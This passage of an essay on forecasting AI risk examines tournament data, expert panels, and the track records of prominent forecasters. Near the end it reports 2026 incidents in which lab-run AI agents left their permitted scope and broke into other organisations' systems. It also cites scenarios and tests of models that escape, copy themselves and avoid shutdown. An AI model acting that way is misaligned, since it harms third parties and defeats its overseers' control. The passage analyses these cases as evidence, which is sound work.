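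A more basic reason to expect a correlation near zero is that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups make the same predictions for 2024, they will get the same scores, even if one group is completely right about 2100.

#### The AI questions alone

The four AI results favour the experts, who were also the more worried group. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they may be little more than a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

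Forecasts of how much developers would spend support the same conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Superforecasters put the cost of the largest training run at $35 million, while experts of all kinds put it at $60 million, the same as Epoch's estimate. But the experts did badly at forecasting growth in spending. They expected it to grow by 5.7% to 19.5% a year and the superforecasters expected 6.4% to 11%, whereas Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%.

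These comparisons are only between groups. To connect accuracy about AI with views on extinction, one would have to show that *within* each group, the people who predicted AI best were also more worried. The overall correlations don't separate out the AI questions.

A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed to evidence from Scott Alexander's annual forecasting contests. Alexander had picked out a few forecasters who did especially well, including a team called Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus. According to the commenter, both put the risk of AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter also cautioned that the evidence covers only a handful of cases that Alexander happened to notice, and that some of these forecasters belong to overlapping communities.

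The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, both groups' forecasts will have been badly wrong, the superforecasters' more so.

### Predicting what other people will forecast

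Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit extinction poorly because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. One substitute is *intersubjective accuracy*, which measures how well a participant predicts other participants' forecasts and can be scored without waiting for the outcome. If the median expert forecast is 3%, a participant who guessed 4% scores well and one who guessed 30% scores badly.

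The method assumes that other people are trying to find the truth. If they are, and you have no reason to expect them to err in a particular direction, your best guess at their answer is also a good guess at the truth. Dissenters do expect others to err in a particular direction, but they can still do well by stating their own view and separately predicting that nobody will share it.

In the XPT, participants with higher intersubjective accuracy, meaning they were better at predicting other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI was 0.088%, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. There is some evidence that people who do well on this measure also predict short-run events well, which would count in the sceptics' favour.

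However, the link may partly result from measuring errors in percentage points. People often assume that others think more or less as they do, and Karger and Rosenberg's 2025 paper reports that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. Suppose two participants each assume that everyone agrees with them, and one believes the risk is 50% while the other believes it is zero. If the true median is 3%, the first is wrong by 47 percentage points and the second by only 3. This mistake lowers the scores of people with high estimates far more than those of people with low ones, so low estimates will go with good scores even if they are no closer to the truth. Measuring errors as ratios would make the two participants' scores more even, and an estimate of zero would score very badly.

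Intersubjective accuracy is more useful as a check on individual dissenters. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but correctly predicts that superforecasters will say less than 1% at least knows what they are disagreeing with. Someone who expected them to say 30% has misjudged how unusual their own view is. (Another method, the surprisingly popular answer, also asks people to predict what others will say, but uses the predictions to choose between answers, not to score people.)

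### Participants' criticisms

Several participants complained afterwards that the tournament spread the debate across too many questions. Teams had dozens to answer, and AI was only one of the subjects. One participant, commenting on the announcement, said that the discussion took place in slow comment threads, when a complicated disagreement needed calls. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and then often waiting more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. This participant had about a dozen teammates, who mostly used anonymous usernames.

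Each side thought the other knew too little, and both may have been right. One superforecaster who was worried about AI couldn't get sceptical colleagues to look closely at recent progress, which they took for another round of hype. A participant with the opposite view found that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious critics.

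Some participants also doubted the quality of the superforecasters. One said the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't, and another remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 people will ever live in the future. A few absurd answers like that have little effect on a median. The 2025 results also partly address the doubt, since superforecasters and experts both easily outscored the educated public. But those results can't show whether anyone thought carefully about extinction.

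The choice of experts is a more serious problem. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter also observed that spending months debating existential risks with strangers was an odder commitment for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who signed up may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The experts' 3% may therefore be higher than a wider group of AI researchers would have given under the same conditions. However, the AI Impacts surveys, which draw on a much wider group, found medians of 5% or more.

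The answer format may have affected the tournament's forecasts. When the organisers surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower if people answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said this probably affected tournament participants less, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the point accepted this but said that even an effect a hundred times smaller would change the experts' numbers a great deal. Randomly assigning experts to one format or the other would be a simple test. Until somebody does it, the ratio between 3% and 0.38% is more trustworthy than either number, though still uncertain, because the two groups may not be equally susceptible to the format.

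### Looking for evidence that would change minds

The institute responded to the complaint about shallow debate with a smaller project on AI. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote and talked on video calls in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The table gives the median answers from the report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, as summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute.

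| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
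| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the economy close to nothing, for at least a million years. The concerned group moved a little towards the sceptics, but not mainly because the sceptics persuaded them. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

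Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected centuries to pass before AI replaced people as the main force in the world. They also thought that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger better than the other group expected.

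#### How a crux works

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the risk as much as possible. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 60% chance of a particular warning sign by 2030. If it appears, their estimate will rise to 30%, and if not, it will fall to 17.5%. (The average of these, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 25%. If it weren't, they should change their estimate now.) A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives the warning sign a 10% chance, and would move to 6.4% if it appeared and 0.4% if it didn't. The gap between them, now 24 percentage points, would shrink to 23.6 if the sign appeared and 17.1 if it didn't.

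In this invented case, answering a question that matters to both people would leave most of their disagreement in place, and the best real questions reduced disagreement even less. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

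The same question could still be very informative for one person. At least half of the people in each group had a crux that was 5–10% as informative as learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For a sceptic at 1%, this could be an event with a 20% chance that would raise the estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The rise would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but barely narrow a gap of more than 20 points.

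The two groups also cared about different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about whether alignment research would succeed, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects take up much of the public debate, but neither group would have changed its view much because of them. Most of the XPT's resolved AI questions were about test scores, which neither side thought should change its view of the risk very much.

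The question of whether people's own peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups. The institute thinks this is probably because a trusted colleague would change their mind in response to new evidence. But if everyone waits for everyone else, opinion in each group could stay the same for a long time and then shift all at once.

The two groups' disagreements on particular questions reflected a difference in method. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after people arrived on their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The institute would like to find out whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse, which could one day help identify in advance which dissenters deserve more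 weight. This project couldn't test that, since it had only 22 participants, who were chosen for their strong disagreement.

The sceptics did not think their low risk estimates made the issue unimportant. One wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies.

### The LEAP panel in 2025 and 2026

The XPT collected its last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. Since 2025, the institute has surveyed a standing panel, LEAP, made up of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematics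 problems. Even so, most of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than the heads of AI laboratories were predicting. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

For one of the panel's early results, the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert answered 23%. The report at first presented this prediction about opinions as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Critics in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the two are different, and the institute corrected the wording. If every expert were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they could also be sure that most of the panel would not.

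One forecast from the panel's fourth wave, collected in November and December 2025, has already proved far too low. The median expert expected the best AI score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

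A reader of that post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The previous four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by three. A model that solves five of 15 could plausibly have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast of the score was clearly wrong, but with so few problems the score is only a rough measure of how wrong they were about AI.

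Forecasters did better in a different survey, about AI progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills. Epoch thinks this was partly because some people judged the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Extending the trend is the simple method that individual XPT participants had also failed to beat.

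The panel's eighth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was the first to repeat a question from the first wave in summer 2025. The institute could therefore compare panellists who had raised their estimates after surprises like GPT-5.2's score with those who hadn't.

In the fourth wave, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. On the programming test, that tendency would have put them closer to the result. Forecasts varied much more within each group than between the two. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. One early result on 15 problems can't show which panellists are most accurate, and the institute's post on that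 wave did not name a subgroup that had done better. The institute wrote that it looked forward to identifying the most accurate panellists and seeing what they believe about other topics.

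## The records of individual AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has not yet named its most accurate panellists, so finding out which individuals forecast AI well requires going back to what they wrote years ago. The best-known dissenters left an extensive record, including debates, bets and a year-by-year scenario.

A fair reading of a forecaster's record follows three rules. The forecaster must have put the prediction on record before the outcome. Someone who disagrees with the forecaster must be able to check whether the prediction came true. Whoever compiles the record must count misses as well as hits.

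Both kinds of dissenter break these rules. Yudkowsky has claimed credit for an argument he remembers making in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson: people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", so one general system should be able to master many subjects. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the debate, reports that a search of the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" didn't find it. The title of Marcus's March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, gives no date or measure for checking the claim. Such claims may still be true, but they aren't evidence of forecasting skill. A reader of the 2023 review compared them to astrology, whose statements people later interpret as correct predictions.

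### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in an essay, "Death with Dignity", that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The essay contained few arguments but alarmed many readers, and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel concluded that they were deferring to Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has thought about it for a long time. He gave six examples of what he considered Yudkowsky's overconfidence. Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

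| Example | What Yudkowsky claimed or did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology (1999) | It would arrive by 2010 at the latest, with extinction as the default result | Did not happen |
| His own team's AI (2001) | It would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Did not happen |
| Debate with Hanson (from 2008) | A small team with little computing power could suddenly build an AI able to take over the world | Open, but AI progress so far has needed enormous computing power |
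| Early arguments for AI risk (by the early 2010s) | They justified a probability of doom of around 50% | Open |
| Coherence arguments (2016) | They strongly support the case for AI risk | Researchers disagree |
| His own mistakes | He had not publicly taken them into account | Not a forecast |

The nanotechnology forecast is the closest parallel to Yudkowsky's present view. He expected machines that build things atom by atom to arrive suddenly, and thought people were almost certain to misuse them. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. Its founders originally meant to build a superintelligence themselves, and quickly, because they saw no other way to control nanotechnology.

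*Coherence arguments* start from a theorem that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising a single score. Yudkowsky used this theorem to support the case that advanced AI would be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that almost any behaviour can be described as maximising some score, so the theorem alone predicts little about what an AI will do.

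Only Yudkowsky's forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team's AI meet the first two rules. Even the forecast about his team's AI gave a wide range of dates, and his institute added that the date was only a guess that depended heavily on funding. The examples about early risk arguments and coherence are judgements about how strong an argument was, and someone who finds the argument convincing will reject them.

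The list also breaks the third rule, as Garfinkel acknowledges by calling his examples cherry-picked. Two clear misses would be an excellent record out of fifty predictions and a terrible one out of three, and the list doesn't show how many Yudkowsky made. It does show that at least twice, including once in a forecast about everyone dying, he expected a dramatic technological change much sooner than it came.

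### Replies and corrections

Some readers objected that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the failed forecasts. On his website, Yudkowsky tells visitors to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel replied that the forecasts were not like a foolish school essay, because few people of that age start an organisation and spend years trying to prevent an extinction they have predicted.

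Disavowing a failed forecast doesn't remove it from someone's record, but it matters whether they learned from it. Garfinkel found no sign that Yudkowsky did. However, Yudkowsky had discussed his 1999 forecasts in an imaginary dialogue he published in 2021. He wrote there that hardly anyone around him in 1999 put probabilities on predictions, and that being plainly wrong had helped him notice his mistake.

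In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made the broader objection that counting errors in public statements favours people who say little. He argued that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that a mixed record comes with attempting it. Most people with cleaner records have never made any big claims. Yudkowsky developed much of the case for AI risk when few others took it seriously, and many people have since moved towards his view.

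Garfinkel agrees that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, but considers it a separate question whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. Suppose that in 2020 someone had put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. When Russia invaded Ukraine, other people would have raised their estimates, though not to near 50%. In Garfinkel's view, the person who gave the 50% estimate may have had a valuable insight that others missed, and may also have been badly overconfident.

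Being early can count for or against a forecaster. Pioneers have had longer to think about the subject, but they may be attached to their theory, or may have reached it first because they believed more than the evidence then supported. Garfinkel adds that people who first dismiss an idea and later change their minds have shown some openness. His example is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who came to take AI risk seriously and then wrote an analysis of why he had dismissed it.

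Ngo also thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he would correct for that and then give Yudkowsky's views a good deal of weight. He illustrates this with a project whose value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Yudkowsky puts the probability that they are right at 90%, and Ngo puts it at 10%. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then averages the two with 30% of the weight on Yudkowsky's figure and 70% on his own, which gives about 20%. Deferring to Yudkowsky this much therefore doubles the project's expected value. Ngo regards a factor of two as small compared with the other uncertainties in grants for such projects.

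Shah thinks the differences are often thousands of times larger. Preventing a pandemic that would otherwise wipe out humanity makes a difference in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if AI is less than 50% likely to do so. Ngo and Shah would give very different advice on grants, but neither they nor Garfinkel recommend adopting Yudkowsky's stated probability.

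Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't adequately supported his main claim. He had collected evidence against Yudkowsky's reliability without properly weighing it against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. He said he had picked the examples that immediately came to mind, and that he would now add caveats to the coherence example or drop it. He would also make clearer that his criticism of Yudkowsky in the debate with Hanson was about his high confidence in a sudden jump in AI ability, since the arguments available in the 2000s had large gaps. He still thinks Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

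### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson is a fairer sample than Garfinkel's list, because a reviewer can score the predictions in one text instead of choosing them from a lifetime of writing. It also tests both kinds of dissenter, since Hanson puts the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, though they may not mean the same thing by doom.

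Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains both exchanges. "Foom" is their word for one AI improving itself until it far outstrips everything else, within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights building such an AI in a basement. In 2011 he guessed that about ten more insights were needed.

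Hanson compared a mind to a city. He said few people would move to a better-planned New York built in the desert, because a city's power comes from what is already in it. Similarly, he thought an AI would need a vast stock of knowledge and skills. He expected many projects to build up this stock together, and thought a small team working alone could not compete with them.

For each question, the 2023 review compares how surprised a reader who believed Yudkowsky and one who believed Hanson would have been by what happened.

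| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | More accurate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky |
| Can one AI system easily use what another has learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
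| Are clever algorithms much more important than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. But the computing power researchers used to train AI doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and this increase drove most of the progress. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods on a larger scale, which is a good description of what happened.

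Hanson was just as wrong about Cyc, which modern AI systems don't need. In 2011 he also said that the most likely way to get the contents of human heads into machines was to scan and simulate brains. Developers found it easier to train models on what people had written. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008.

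The reviewer concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, and that weighting the questions differently would give anything from a draw to a clear win for him. Two of the questions overlap. Whether AI systems can use what other systems have learned and whether one project's improvements help other projects both depend on whether AI designs become standardised, as they did when most developers adopted the same type of neural network. If those two questions count as one, Hanson and Yudkowsky are level. The verdicts come from a single reviewer who skimmed parts of the 700 pages, and some readers thought the reviewer had misread the evidence.

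The reviewer left some questions undecided, including how much AI needs human knowledge. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow programs like this to improve quickly without human knowledge. Language models, the most general AI systems so far, are evidence for Hanson's side because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

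The score is only indirect evidence about the size of the risk. If advanced AI needs huge data centres, a basement project is unlikely to surprise the world, and people have more chances to notice trouble. Garfinkel thinks this undermines the early case for AI doom, which relied on a sudden jump in ability. But MIRI now argues that a superintelligence would very likely have the wrong goals, and needing a huge data centre wouldn't change that. Hanson himself told the Jane Street audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should be working on the problem.

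### The olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano later replaced Hanson as the best-known defender of gradual progress, though Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance. In November 2021 he and Yudkowsky looked for near-term predictions they disagreed on. Yudkowsky thought it less likely than Christiano did that the world economy would double over a four-year period before the end of the world, but that would take a long time to settle. They agreed to compare forecasts of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025.

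*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers had to finish the AI before the contest, and it had to work within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would meet the challenge, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

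Shortly before the 2025 International Math Olympiad, no AI had reached gold medal standard, though Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024 (Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*). That July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached it. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

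The *likelihood ratio* shows how far this should move someone towards Yudkowsky. It is the probability that he gave to the outcome divided by the probability that Christiano gave to it:

$$\frac{0.16}{0.08}=2$$

A person who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had reached gold standard, the odds would have favoured Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Raising a person's confidence in Yudkowsky from 50% to above 99% would take seven independent results this strong.

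Even 2 to 1 is probably too high. One commenter said neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested about 1.05 to 1. Christiano largely agreed, and pointed out that people want to know whose theory of AI is right, whereas the bet compared a few hours of thought about mathematics contests. It tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little to do with their deeper disagreements.

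Christiano's other forecast did well. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems in 2025 and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's definition. This result doesn't count for or against Yudkowsky, because he hadn't given a probability.

Both men forecast the gold medal badly. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A reader of Christiano's post set up a play-money market on the question, which drew a handful of traders. Its price was 58% before one of them bet it down to 40%. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano, and much closer than the XPT's superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, but he was further off than the market.

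Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard take-off from 30% to 50%. Few forecasters say beforehand how a result would change their estimates, and doing so makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a longer public record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He rates the risk from AI higher than the mainstream does. In 2024 he told The New York Times that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

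*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the story's first three years. The totals below correct two small errors in the published table.

| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

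The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that were fully correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when forecasting further ahead. One of his most impressive predictions was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. He wrongly predicted that enthusiasm for AI would begin to fade in 2024 and that many new chip factories would ease the chip shortage. His predictions about technical details were more accurate than those about society, and on the whole he underestimated what AI could do.

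Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists three more of Kokotajlo's misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-made propaganda, which didn't happen.

Most of the people who have graded Kokotajlo have some connection to him. Alexander, who wrote that post, co-wrote *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's next scenario. The grader of the 35 predictions was more independent, but spent only about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. He or she also changed several scores after comments from Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*. When the grader had an AI model score the 2022 and 2023 predictions again, its scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, which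 explains some of the gap, but it still suggests that a different grader might have produced a noticeably different table. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, interviewed Kokotajlo after the story's last year had begun and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

The scenario has no probabilities, so nobody can measure Kokotajlo's calibration. The 35 predictions also vary greatly in difficulty, from the exact size of a training run to the statement that "the hype is building". Many of them depend on how fast language models would improve, so the 19 successes are much weaker evidence than 19 independent ones would be, as in the calculation about lucky forecasters. Still, he published a detailed scenario early and much of it came true, which is better evidence of skill in forecasting the pace of AI than anyone else discussed here has produced.

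*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes superhuman AI systems that could take control away from humanity. In 2026 its authors graded their own predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except possibly for the size of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies keep such details secret.

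The group deserves credit for publishing a possible miss, but because it grades its own forecasts, it decides what counts as close enough. The grading also covers the least controversial part of the scenario. An accurate forecast of computing power in 2025 supports the group's view of how fast AI is advancing, but gives little support to its view of what goals the resulting systems will have.

### Marcus and LeCun on the limits of language models

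The sceptics' most checkable predictions are about what language models can't do. In January 2022 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't know it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. Developers may have trained later models on his example, and many models now learn from images too, but they can also handle new versions of the question. LeCun underestimated what a model can learn from text. Yudkowsky also misjudged this kind of training, by expecting it to need less computing power than it did.

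In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to remain unreliable. A model writes an answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

$$(1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the olympiad result, where the model had to reason at length and still solved five problems. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and newer models often detect an error and go back. LeCun's argument may still hold for tasks where a model can't detect its mistakes. He gave no date for his wider claim, that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence,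 and it remains open.

Marcus gives dates more often. In March 2024 he predicted on X that the year would end with seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, a price war, no robust solution to hallucinations, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. All of this was broadly right. He also predicted no massive advance, which is harder to judge. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A reasoning model reached olympiad gold ten months later, though the first ones had looked like a modest step to some people.

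His longer-range predictions look less secure. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that in 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks:

- follow what is happening in a film;
- reliably answer questions about a novel;
- cook competently in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

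Musk didn't take the bet. AI has advanced quickly on every task except cooking, and Marcus would be wrong if it managed three of the tasks. But words such as "reliably" and "any" leave a lot of room for argument, and three years remain.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a different bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the ten are writing a book of Pulitzer quality, writing a screenplay of Oscar quality and making a scientific discovery of Nobel quality, so AI would have to manage at least one of these. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage gives $20,000 if AI falls short. At those odds, the bet is good for anyone who thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short, so accepting it shows little about how confident Marcus is. Brundage had to be more than 91% sure of winning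 to expect to come out ahead.

LeCun's low estimate of the risk rests partly on his belief that present methods won't produce superhuman AI, so each capability he wrongly ruled out weakens his case somewhat. He also believes people will be able to build AI they can control, but his record on language models is little evidence about that. Marcus wants strict regulation whether or not language models keep improving, so a lost bet would give him no reason to worry less.

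### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, agents run by AI laboratories acted outside their permitted scope, and some broke into other organisations' systems. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems would pursue goals in ways their developers hadn't intended, and the incidents fit that warning. But the warning gave no date, so a summer without such incidents wouldn't have counted against it.

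Suppose someone who thinks doom nearly certain would have given a 90% chance to at least one such incident by the end of 2026. Someone with a p(doom) of 5%, who expects careless testing but a manageable problem, might have said 70%. The likelihood ratio would then favour the first view by only about 1.3 to 1. Someone who thought AI systems would remain tools that stay within their instructions might have said 30%, and the incidents would favour the first view over this one by 3 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show why the incidents are stronger evidence against the view that AI systems will stay within their instructions than for near-certain doom.

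Specific forecasts are rarer. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would cause a serious incident in 2025, with billions in damage or hundreds of people dead, and judges it likely false. A break-in the following summer doesn't make that forecast correct, because the break-in happened in the wrong year and nobody has reported deaths on that scale.

*AI 2027* comes closer. In its account of January 2027, a laboratory's safety team finds that the newest model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Real agents were breaking into other companies' systems about six months before that date. This is a partial success, and if anything the predicted date was too late. However, the scenario describes what a model could do if it wanted to escape, which doesn't explain why the real agents left their permitted scope.

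In 2011, Hanson said that most software is "socially compliant", unlike a chimpanzee, which may work well for hours and then smash everything. He thought people would be relatively safe as long as software stayed that way, and said he wouldn't want to buy software that didn't (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Some of the most capable agents are no longer socially compliant. It is less clear whether he was right that customers will refuse to buy them.

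The incidents don't fit everything Yudkowsky said in 2011 either. He described a secret project whose AI would become far more capable than people before outsiders knew about it. The agents of 2026 came from large, well-known companies, did limited damage and left people time to respond. For a better test, each side could predict, before the next generation of models, how often agents will leave their permitted scope once developers have added safeguards against the 2026 incidents. People who expect safety measures to keep up should predict a falling rate, while those who expect them to fail as models improve should say how capable models will be when the rate starts to rise.

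## Past dissenters, and whether being right on one subject carries over to another

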